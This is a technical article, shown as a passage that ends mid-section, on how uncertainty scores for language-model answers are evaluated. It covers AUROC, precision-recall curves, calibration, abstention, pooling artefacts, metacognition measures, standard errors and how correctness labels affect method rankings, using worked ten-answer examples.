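# Evaluating Uncertainty Scores for Generated Text: Ranking, Calibration, Selective Prediction and the Choice of Metric

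## What is scored: answers, uncertainty scores and correctness

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so readers who don't already know the answer can hardly tell them apart. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to put a number on this risk. For language models, that number is usually an uncertainty score for each answer, and a higher score indicates that the answer is more likely to be wrong. An answer's confidence gives the same information in reverse, with higher values for answers more likely to be correct.

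A system with such a score can hold back its doubtful answers. It can also pass the question to a human operator, as Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues suggest in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using seven metrics. They found that how well a method works depends on the type of task and on how the model generates its answers. The choice of metric can also change which method performs best.

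### How a test is set up

In each test, researchers collect questions, usually with reference answers, and a model answers each one. A scoring method assigns each answer an uncertainty score without using the reference answer. Separately, a correctness function labels each answer correct or wrong. This function may be a measure of word overlap with the reference, a second language model acting as judge, a unit test for code, or a person. A metric then compares the scores with the labels and produces one number. Because the metric uses only the scores and labels, a labelling error counts against the scoring method just as a real misjudgement by the method would.

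*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) used about 8,000 questions from each of two question-answering datasets. It counted an answer as correct when its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The uncertainty score and the correctness label can come from different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), the model generated ten answers to each question at a high temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. The uncertainty score came from those ten answers, while the label came from a separate answer that the model generated at a low temperature as its best attempt.

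Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, distinguish uncertainty from confidence. They define uncertainty as a property of the question, measured by how widely the model's possible answers vary, and confidence as a property of the question together with one particular answer. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in eight samples out of ten and Sydney in the other two. The uncertainty is the same whichever answer the user receives, but the confidence should be higher for Canberra. Lin and colleagues found that confidence was the more reliable guide to whether a given answer was correct, and they criticise earlier work for ignoring the difference. Both kinds of score remain in use, and evaluations assign a question-level score to the answer the model gave.

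### Kinds of uncertainty score

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of mutually exclusive classes, and its probability for the chosen class can be used directly as its confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out that with generated text, the possible responses are practically unlimited and the model produces a new probability distribution at every token. Two different strings can also mean the same thing.

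The cheapest score is the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer *s* to the question *x*:

P(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × p(s_N | s₁, …, s_{N−1}, x)

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each at most 1, so long answers get low values almost regardless of content. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, and twenty give 0.12. The length-normalised form takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as assuming that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length, which is sometimes roughly true. In their experiments, normalising made a large difference on a dataset with both long and short reference answers, and no difference on a dataset where nearly all the reference answers were very short.

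Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures the scatter of meanings instead of strings. The model samples several answers, a second model groups those that imply each other, and the score is the entropy of the resulting distribution over the groups *c*:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the first two answers now share one meaning, with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy falls to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete variant for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. It estimates the probability of each meaning as the share of sampled answers with that meaning.

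Scores based on sampling agreement also need only the text. The simplest counts the distinct meanings among the samples. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the question is which city had Zeus as its patron god, and the samples "Olympia", a full sentence naming Olympia, and "Corinth" count as two meanings. Some answers, such as "Olympia" and "Greece", are only partly alike, so finer versions rate the similarity of every pair of samples between 0 and 1 and give high confidence to an answer that resembles most of the others.

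In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the model a new prompt that repeats the original question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "True". On short-answer tasks, the score improved markedly when the prompt also showed other answers the model had sampled.

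Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is a figure such as "80%" that the model writes with its answer or in reply to a follow-up request. It requires no access to probabilities and no extra sampling.

| Score | Range | What it is a probability of | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0 to 1 | The model generating this exact string | Yes |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0 to 1 | Nothing; it is an average over tokens | Yes |
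| Semantic entropy | 0 upwards | Nothing | Yes, except in the discrete variant |
| Sampling agreement | A count, or a similarity that is often between 0 and 1 | Nothing in general | No |
| P(True) | 0 to 1 | The answer being correct, according to the model | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Set by the prompt, often 0 to 100% | The answer being correct, if the prompt asks for that | No |

Only the last two are meant to estimate the probability that matters to a user. The sequence probability is the probability of one exact wording, and it can be low even when the model puts nearly all its probability on a single answer, because that probability may be spread over dozens of phrasings. For this reason, Kuhn and colleagues preferred a metric that depends only on the order of the scores. Testing the probabilities themselves would have required summing over every possible phrasing of the correct answer,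 which is infeasible.

Vashurin and colleagues give a scale to scores that lack a natural one by fitting a function from raw score to expected quality on a separate set of answers of known quality. They either average the quality within bins of similar scores, which can change the order of the answers, or fit a monotonic curve, which keeps the order. Both methods need graded examples that resemble the questions the scores will later be used on.

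### Order, values and abstention

One can ask whether the score puts correct answers above wrong ones. This is ranking, and the usual metric is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. One can also ask whether the values are right, so that of all answers with confidence 0.8 about 80% are correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, write this condition, calibration, as

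E[ f(s | x) | C(x, s) = c ] = c for every value c

where C is the confidence and f is the correctness function, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The remaining question is practical. If the system declines to answer whenever confidence is low, are the answers it does give more accurate, and by enough to make up for the ones it withholds? This is selective prediction.

Good results on ranking, calibration or abstention do not necessarily carry over to the other two. Halving every confidence leaves the order unchanged, so a system that withholds the least confident tenth of its answers still withholds the same ones, but confidences that were calibrated no longer are. A model that is correct 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. Ranking and abstention are more closely related but still differ,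 because the benefit of withholding a tenth of the answers depends on how many of the errors are in that tenth, and the order of the remaining answers does not affect it.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model, using only trivia questions, to predict the probability that it would answer a question correctly before it answered. They then tested the predictions on arithmetic. The predictions ranked the arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.864 on trivia. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), was worse on arithmetic, at 0.194 compared with 0.151. When the training included arithmetic and other tasks, the Brier score on arithmetic fell to 0.042, and the AUROC, already high, rose to 0.987.

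The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so these figures alone do not show whether the problem was ranking or calibration. The calibration curves show more directly that predictions outside trivia were often badly calibrated, and mostly too low. A developer could have sorted the arithmetic questions well by this score, but a user who took its values literally would have trusted the model too little.

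Researchers do not test all methods the same way. The survey table of Ou and colleagues lists calibration among the usual evaluations for every Bayesian method, meaning one that treats the model's parameters as uncertain, but lists only ranking for most methods based on agreement between samples. Published results for the two families therefore often measure different properties.

### From character recognition to generated text

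Abstention is the oldest of these ideas. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered machines that read printed characters blurred by worn type or electrical noise. He looked for the system with the lowest expected loss, given a weight for each consequence of a decision, or the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. The resulting "reject option" leaves an input unclassified when no class is probable enough. Chow later showed that errors fall steadily as rejections rise, but the optimal trade-off he derived requires exact probabilities, and real classifiers only have estimates.

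Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed plotting a classifier's accuracy against the share of cases it rejects. They applied this to diagnosis from gene-expression data, where a doctor may prefer no prediction to an unreliable one. The curves of two classifiers can cross. In one simulation, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate and a random forest 85% when both had to classify every case, but the random forest was more accurate when both could reject half the cases. Nadeem and colleagues concluded that comparing classifiers without a reject option does not show which is better with one.

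In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) applied general uncertainty measures to models that produce sequences such as translations and speech transcripts. Earlier researchers had mostly trained a separate error detector for each task, which required labels for individual tokens. Those labels suit translation poorly because a valid translation may order its words differently from the reference. Malinin and Gales instead computed uncertainty from the entropy of an ensemble and the disagreement among its models, and divided by length to make long and short outputs comparable.

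Kuhn and colleagues scored uncertainty in free-form answers from a single unmodified language model, and Farquhar and colleagues extended the work to more models and to whole biographies. The later paper also narrowed the aim to detecting "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another run may give a different one. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may give the right mutation on one run and a neighbouring one on the next. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample, so semantic entropy will be low even though the answer is wrong. A score based only on variation between samples cannot catch such errors, but they still count against it in any test that labels answers only as correct or wrong.

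The language models in these studies are several generations old, and their accuracy figures are of historical interest. The experimental design has lasted better, and in 2026 Ou and colleagues still used one of the two datasets that Kuhn and colleagues used.

### The ten-answer example

The metrics are easier to compare on data small enough to check by hand. Suppose a model has answered ten questions, six correctly and four incorrectly, and two scores, A and B, each rank the answers from most to least confident. Both use the same set of ten confidence values.

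| Position | Confidence | Answer at this position under score A | Answer at this position under score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | wrong | correct |
| 2 | 0.90 | correct | correct |
| 3 | 0.85 | correct | correct |
| 4 | 0.80 | correct | wrong |
| 5 | 0.75 | correct | correct |
| 6 | 0.70 | correct | wrong |
| 7 | 0.60 | correct | correct |
| 8 | 0.40 | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | 0.30 | wrong | correct |
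| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | wrong |

Each row shows one position in each ordering, so its two entries may be different answers. Score A ranks one wrong answer first but places the other three below every correct answer. Score B ranks three correct answers first, then alternates between wrong and correct answers. Both scores have the same answers, labels and set of confidence values, so any difference between their results on a metric comes from where the four errors fall.

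## Ranking by pairs: the area under the ROC curve

The usual metric for ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, report it because a score can detect errors only if it ranks them as more uncertain than correct answers. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, use it as one of their two main metrics.

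### Counting pairs

Take every pair that consists of one correct and one wrong answer. The pair counts 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 if the wrong answer has the higher confidence. AUROC is the average over all such pairs:

AUROC = Pr(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ Pr(C⁺ = C⁻)

Here C⁺ is the confidence of a randomly drawn correct answer and C⁻ that of a randomly drawn wrong one.

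The ten-answer example has six correct and four wrong answers, which gives 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Score A ranks one wrong answer first, so all six of its pairs are in the wrong order. It ranks the other three wrong answers below every correct one, so their 18 pairs are in the right order. Score B ranks the wrong answers 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th, with three, four, five and six correct answers above them, so it also puts 18 pairs in the right order. Both scores have an AUROC of 18/24, or 0.75.

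With thousands of answers it is quicker to add up ranks. Number the answers from 1 for the least confident upwards, and let R be the sum of the ranks of the n₁ correct answers. With n₀ wrong answers and no ties,

AUROC = (R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁n₀)

In the example R is 39 under both scores, and (39 − 21)/24 is again 0.75.

The name comes from a third way to compute the same number. We accept every answer that scores above a threshold, and plot the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. This ROC curve plots one cumulative distribution against another, and the area under it equals the average over pairs.

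A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. A random ranking has an AUROC of about 0.5, and so does a score that gives every answer the same value. Values below 0.5 mean that wrong answers tend to get more confidence than correct ones. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how much the meaning of a model's answers changed when they paraphrased the question. As an uncertainty score for Gemma 3 27B, this measure had an AUROC of 0.761 on trivia and 0.334 on school mathematics. Reversing the score would have given 0.666 on the mathematics, but a developer would need labelled mathematics answers to know that it should be reversed. The low mathematics result may come partly from the labels, since Taparia and colleagues judged correctness by word overlap with the reference answer, which is a rough criterion for arithmetic.

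### What a measure of order ignores

AUROC stays the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order and ties, such as taking logarithms. One table can therefore compare semantic entropy with P(True), although their ranges differ. Length normalisation, however, which divides an answer's log-probability by its length, can change the AUROC because the divisor varies between answers and can reorder them.

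The share of wrong answers has no direct effect either. If every wrong answer in the example appeared twice, 36 of 48 pairs would be in the right order, and the AUROC would still be 0.75. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) defends AUROC on the ground that it stays the same when a classifier behaves identically on data with a different class balance, while accuracy and several other common metrics can change radically.

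AUROC doesn't measure calibration. A score that gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that AUROC is not strictly proper, because a strictly proper score is best only when the reported probabilities are the true ones.

AUROC also doesn't reflect where in the ranking the mistakes fall. Scores A and B both have an AUROC of 0.75, but A's most confident answer is wrong, while B's three most confident answers are all correct. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) constructs a similar pair of examples, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78. The second has a group of highly accurate, high-confidence predictions that would matter a great deal to a user, but this group barely affects the AUROC.

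### Precision, recall and the choice of positive class

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, gives more weight to the top of the list. It requires choosing one class as positive. Suppose errors are the positive class, and a reviewer works through the answers from least to most confident. Precision is the share of errors among the answers reviewed so far, and recall is the share of all errors found so far. The curve plots precision against recall. Its area is usually estimated by average precision, the mean of the precision values at each point where the reviewer finds another error.

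With score A, the reviewer finds errors in the first, second, third and tenth answers. The precisions at those answers are 1, 1, 1 and 0.4, which average 0.85. With score B, the errors are in the first, third, fifth and seventh answers. The precisions there are 1, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.57, which average 0.71, so score A is better.

If we instead treat correct answers as positive and start from the most confident, the order of the two scores reverses, although no answer, label or confidence has changed. Score A begins with a mistake, which lowers the precision at every later step, and its average precision is 0.73. Score B begins with three correct answers and gets 0.86.

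| Metric | Score A | Score B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average precision, errors positive | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Average precision, correct answers positive | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The baseline for a random order is the share of positives, so it also depends on which class is treated as positive. In a test as small as this one, a random order does slightly better than the baseline on average. An AUPRC of 0.86 is modest if correct answers are the positive class and 80% of answers are correct, but excellent if errors are the positive class and only 5% of answers are wrong. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls the two versions AUPR-Success and AUPR-Error. A team that wants to send likely errors to a reviewer needs AUPR-Error, while AUPR-Success is better suited to picking out a batch of answers that can go out unchecked.

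Researchers disagree about whether AUPRC should replace AUROC when errors are rare. The thesis on autonomous driving argues that it should, because AUROC can then approach 1 even if the errors are ranked badly. Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and 50 of the correct answers have lower confidence than any of the wrong ones, while the other 950 have higher confidence. The AUROC is 0.95, but a reviewer who starts with the least confident answers has to read 60 to find all 10 errors, and the average precision for errors is only 0.10.

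According to the medical guidance, AUROC is not misleading in such cases. The guidance treats discrimination, the consequences of mistakes and the rarity of an event as separate matters, and attributes the lower AUPRC to the two metrics measuring different things. That seems right for this example, where an error has lower confidence than 95% of correct answers and finding the errors still produces 50 false alarms. But AUROC alone is not enough if the reviewer's workload matters.

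Rank correlations add little to AUROC when answers are labelled only correct or wrong. Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, is 0.43 for both A and B because it depends on the same rank sum as AUROC. Kendall's coefficient counts pairs in the right order minus pairs in the wrong order, and its tie-corrected form is 0.37 for both. A perfect ranking of these ten answers would reach only 0.85 on Spearman's and 0.73 on Kendall's because the labels contain many ties, and these maximums change with the model's accuracy. Rank correlations are more useful when answers have graded quality.

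### Comparing models that make different mistakes

Two scores that rank the same answers from the same model are compared on the same pairs of answers. The pairs differ between models because the models give different answers.

Suppose a better model replaces the one in the ten-answer example, with score A. It now answers the questions in positions 9 and 10 correctly, and its confidence in each rises to a value between 0.40 and 0.95, while everything else stays the same. The model makes two errors instead of four, one at the top of the list and one at the bottom, with eight correct answers between them. Only 8 of the 16 pairs are now in the right order, so the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.50. It falls because the model has eliminated errors that were easy to detect, and the remaining confident error now appears in half of all pairs.

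*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) makes the general objection that comparing AUROCs across models means comparing classifiers on different problems, because each model's mistakes define a separate classification problem. The objection also applies to AUPRC, but not to tasks where the labels are the same for every model, such as many tests of whether an input comes from outside the training domain.

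AUPRC is also hard to compare across models because its baseline rises with the error rate. A random score gets an AUPRC of about 0.40 for finding the errors of a model that is wrong 40% of the time, and about 0.10 if the model is wrong 10% of the time. In the experiments of *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), models typically differed in AUPRC by about as much as they differed in classification performance, which made it hard to tell whether a higher AUPRC came from better error detection or a higher error rate.

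Some critics go further and argue that AUROC rewards a model for being less accurate. They change a classifier's predictions while keeping its confidences fixed, so that AUROC rises as accuracy falls. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) replies that a confidence function takes the prediction as an input, so it would be odd for the confidence to stay fixed when the prediction changes. A model altered until its AUROC reached 1 would also have an advantage, since its users could tell exactly which predictions to trust. Across 523 image classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

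That is good evidence that the area under the ROC curve doesn't generally favor less accurate models, at least among image classifiers. It doesn't show that any particular pair of models is comparable, because the correlation can be near zero even when there are large effects in both directions.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, raise a related complaint that AUROC, AUPRC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve all mix the quality of the uncertainty score with the quality of the model. They illustrate this with the accuracy-rejection curve. If every answer has a quality between 0.9 and 1, the area is high however poor the uncertainty score is. AUROC doesn't have this problem, since a random order gets about 0.5 at any accuracy. A model's ability still affects AUROC by changing which mistakes remain, as in the example above. Two models' AUROCs are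 therefore best read alongside their accuracies, and a claim that one scoring method beats another is safer when both have scored the same answers.

### Pooling datasets and questions

The same kind of confusion can arise with a single model. Suppose it answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 30% accuracy, and a score assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every easy question and 0.4 to every hard one. Within each set, all answers are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

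Pooled together, the 200 questions give 120 correct and 80 wrong answers, or 9,600 pairs:

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set | Hard set | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Hard set | Easy set | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0 |
| Easy set | Easy set | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| Hard set | Hard set | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 1,050 |

The total credit is 7,800, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81. A rival score that put 75% of the pairs in the right order, both within each set and across sets, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.75. That is lower than the crude score's, although the crude score can't detect any errors within either set. The 0.81 also depends on the accuracy of the answers in each set. If accuracy on the second set were 80% instead of 30%, the crude score's AUROC would be 0.60.

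Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) found such reversals in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*. They tested models on a benchmark with four parts, covering audio, images and combinations of the two, where accuracy ranged from about 0.4 to over 0.8. For the model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the score with the best pooled AUROC, 0.637, measured how widely the sampled answers were spread in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Another score, which measured how closely the model's reasoning steps matched the images and sounds in the question, had a pooled AUROC of 0.612. When AUROC was averaged over the four parts, the first score fell to 0.602, below the second at 0.610. For a second model, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.698 when pooled to 0.656 when averaged, because the model tended to state higher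 confidence on the parts where it was more accurate.

Ghinassi and colleagues therefore use the unweighted average of the AUROCs for each dataset as their main figure, which excludes pairs that cross datasets. A pooled AUROC includes those pairs, so it partly measures how well a score separates hard questions from easy ones. That separation is useful in a system that receives both, and the pooled figure is sensible when the pool resembles the questions the system will receive. Benchmark collections are seldom assembled that way, so a pooled figure usually reflects mainly which datasets the researchers chose.

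Questions can play the same role as datasets when a model answers each one several times. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. All ten answers to the first question have a score of 1, and nine are correct. All ten answers to the second have a score of 0, and one is correct. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

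They then tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, collecting about 660,000 responses in all. One of their scores measured how far the most probable token was ahead of the twentieth, averaged over the response. When a correct and a wrong response were paired, the correct one had the higher score 80% of the time if they answered different questions, but only 58% of the time if they answered the same question. Pairs from different questions far outnumbered the rest, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the 80% for those pairs alone. With Gemma 4 26B, the pooled AUROC was 0.763, even though the score was no better than chance at telling a correct response from a wrong one to the same question.

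Part of this gap comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which contain no pairs of a correct and a wrong response. Zhou and colleagues also compared two averages that weight questions more evenly. The AUROC within each question averaged 0.615, while the chance that a question with a higher share of correct responses had a higher mean score averaged 0.740. On questions with both correct and wrong responses, the latter average fell to 0.666, and the 95% interval for the remaining difference between the two averages included zero.

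Most evaluations take one answer per question, so every pair contains answers to two different questions. A high AUROC then shows that the score separates questions the model is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong, which is useful for deciding when to abstain. Choosing the best of several sampled answers instead requires ranking answers to the same question. Semantic entropy can't do this, because it gives every answer to a question the same value.

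### Knowing and knowing that one knows

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in measuring metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish how well a person does a task (type-1 performance) from how well the person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones (type-2 performance). For every possible confidence cut-off, the type-2 ROC curve plots the share of correct answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under this curve is the same AUROC that researchers use for language models.

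Fleming and Lau prefer this area to a simple correlation between confidence and correctness, because a person's general level of confidence affects the correlation. If someone is too modest to report high confidence on any trial, their ratings vary little, which can weaken the correlation even if their private judgement is good. But the area tends to be higher on easy tasks than on hard ones, even if the person's insight into their own answers is unchanged.

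Consider someone who guesses at random in a task with two choices. Half the answers are correct by luck, and no amount of insight could pick those out. The measure known as meta-d′ builds on this link between performance and the best possible insight. It starts from d′, the standard measure of how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A person who detects a signal on 84% of the trials that contain one, and reports one on 16% of those that don't, has a d′ of about 2. If the evidence in both kinds of trial follows normal distributions of equal spread, then d′ and the person's bias towards one response determine the best type-2 curve they could achieve. Meta-d′ works backwards from the curve they did achieve, to the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce it. The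 M-ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′, is 1 for an ideal observer. If the person with a d′ of 2 has a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, and 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost when they judged their confidence.

The correction works less well than intended. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large datasets of human judgements. When he lowered confidence on some correct trials and raised it on some wrong ones, all 17 measures fell, as they should. But many still depended strongly on task performance, and most gave poor agreement when the same people were tested again. In earlier work on the M-ratio, Shekhar and Rahnev found no dependence on performance, whereas Guggenmos, in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found that it correlated with d′ across people.

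Researchers have applied these ideas to language models mostly by making the task resemble a psychology experiment. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe several such attempts, including one by Wang and colleagues, who turned multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones. Such studies generally find weak to moderate efficiency, but the results depend on the task format and on how the researchers elicit confidence. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), the model first makes a judgement and then rates the probability that it was right. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses meta-d′ to study only the effect of the confidence scale given in the prompt.

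M-ratios don't suit open-ended questions, which offer no choice between two alternatives and so provide no separate d′ to divide by. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reported M-ratios for four models on factual questions but later withdrew them. Calculating the ratio for such questions means deriving d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, which keeps the ratio near 1. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected how much more confidence varied among correct answers than among wrong ones. The same objection bears on the M-ratios for trivia questions that *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) starts from.

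Cacioli's replacement comes from information theory. It divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The result is 0 when confidence is uninformative, and computing it doesn't require a two-choice task. On trivia questions it ranged from 0.151 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.300 for the base version of Llama 3 8B, and for all four models it was lowest on science and technology. It ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both datasets. Four small models are not enough to show that the two measures agree in general, but so far the correction has not changed a conclusion about which model's confidence is more informative. How to measure self-knowledge separately from knowledge in language models that answer freely is still an unsolved problem.

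### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A test on a few hundred questions gives only a rough estimate of AUROC. With 300 correct and 100 wrong answers there are 30,000 pairs, but they are far from independent, because each wrong answer appears in 300 of them. The Hanley-McNeil approximation, a standard formula for the standard error (SE), allows for this overlap:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

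Here A is the AUROC, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random positives both outrank a random negative, and Q₂ estimates the chance that a random positive outranks two random negatives. For an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is 0.025 if correct answers are the positive class and 0.031 if errors are. Both are about 0.03, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.81. Treating the 30,000 pairs as independent would have given a standard error of 0.0025, about a tenth as large.

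The number of answers in the rarer class limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. If only 10 of the 400 answers were wrong, the standard error would rise to between 0.06 and 0.09. An accurate model therefore needs a much larger test set for a reliable AUROC estimate.

Published differences between methods are often smaller than these errors. The leading methods in the tests by Ghinassi and colleagues were about 0.01 apart. But two scores computed on the same answers also share much of their sampling error: if the test happens to include several confident mistakes, both AUROCs fall together. The standard error of the difference takes this into account:

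SE(A₁ − A₂)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂

where r is the correlation between the two estimates. Suppose two scores differ by 0.04 and each has a standard error of 0.03. Treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.042 and could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for similar methods, the standard error is 0.019, and the difference is more than twice as large as its error. Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap would miss it.

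The DeLong test estimates this correlation directly from the ranks. A paired bootstrap accounts for it by simulation and also works for other metrics. It draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, to form a sample as large as the original, then records the difference between the two AUROCs on that sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Both scores must be evaluated on the same sample each time, because otherwise the interval ignores the correlation between them.

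Repeating an evaluation on the same questions does not replace this step. Ghinassi and colleagues ran theirs 100 times with different random splits and tie-breaks. For self-consistency, which uses the agreement between sampled answers as confidence, the pooled AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.005 across runs, but the bootstrap interval over questions ran from 0.576 to 0.618. The interval for their own combined score, 0.592 to 0.634, overlapped with it, yet the paired comparison found a significant difference between the two scores.

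If a model answers each question many times, the bootstrap has to resample whole questions with all their answers, as Zhou and colleagues did. Answers to the same question share its difficulty, so resampling them individually would treat hundreds of attempts at one problem as separate problems and make the interval far too narrow.

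## How correctness labels change the ranking of methods

AUROC is computed as if the correctness labels were right, but for generated text the labels come from an imperfect procedure. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) kept the models, questions and uncertainty methods fixed and found that varying only the correctness function changed the ranking of the methods.

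### Correctness functions

The simplest functions count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, possibly with other words in between. If that sequence has m words, then

precision = m / (number of words in the answer)

recall = m / (number of words in the reference)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

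Most evaluations use F1. ROUGE-1 and SQuAD F1 ignore word order, while ROUGE-2 and BLEU compare short runs of words.

Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" has an F1 of 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6 and an F1 of 0.29. If the reference is "George Washington", the wrong answer "George Bush" has an F1 of 0.5. A cut-off of 0.3 would therefore label the sentence about Paris incorrect and "George Bush" correct. Using recall alone avoids the penalty for long answers, but it also gives "Paris, Lyon or Marseille" a score of 1.

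A metric's implementation can matter as much as its definition. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that the usual implementations of ROUGE-2 return 0 if the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and those of BLEU return 0 if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in the standard datasets have one or two words, so even a perfect match can score 0.

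Embedding methods compare the meanings of the answer and the reference instead of their words. A small language model turns the texts into vectors, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. SentenceBERT uses one vector for each text, and BERTScore matches each token of the answer with the most similar token of the reference. These methods can recognise a paraphrase, but they may also give a high similarity score to a sentence with one wrong name.

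A judge model takes the question, the reference answer and the generated answer, and classifies the two answers as having the same meaning or not. Santilli and colleagues also count AlignScore as a judge. It is a smaller model trained to rate how well one text supports another.

For some tasks, a program can check correctness exactly, by running unit tests on generated code or verifying that a text obeys stated constraints. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) covers a related case, where the model calls a software tool and the evaluation compares its call with a ground-truth response. Human annotation remains the usual standard for free text, but it is expensive, so researchers mostly use it on small samples to test the automatic correctness functions.

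### Cut-offs

AUROC needs two classes, so researchers choose a cut-off that turns a similarity score into a correct or incorrect label. Most of the earlier papers that Santilli and colleagues list used a single cut-off, such as 0.5 for ROUGE-L, 0.3 for SQuAD F1 or 0.9 for SentenceBERT.

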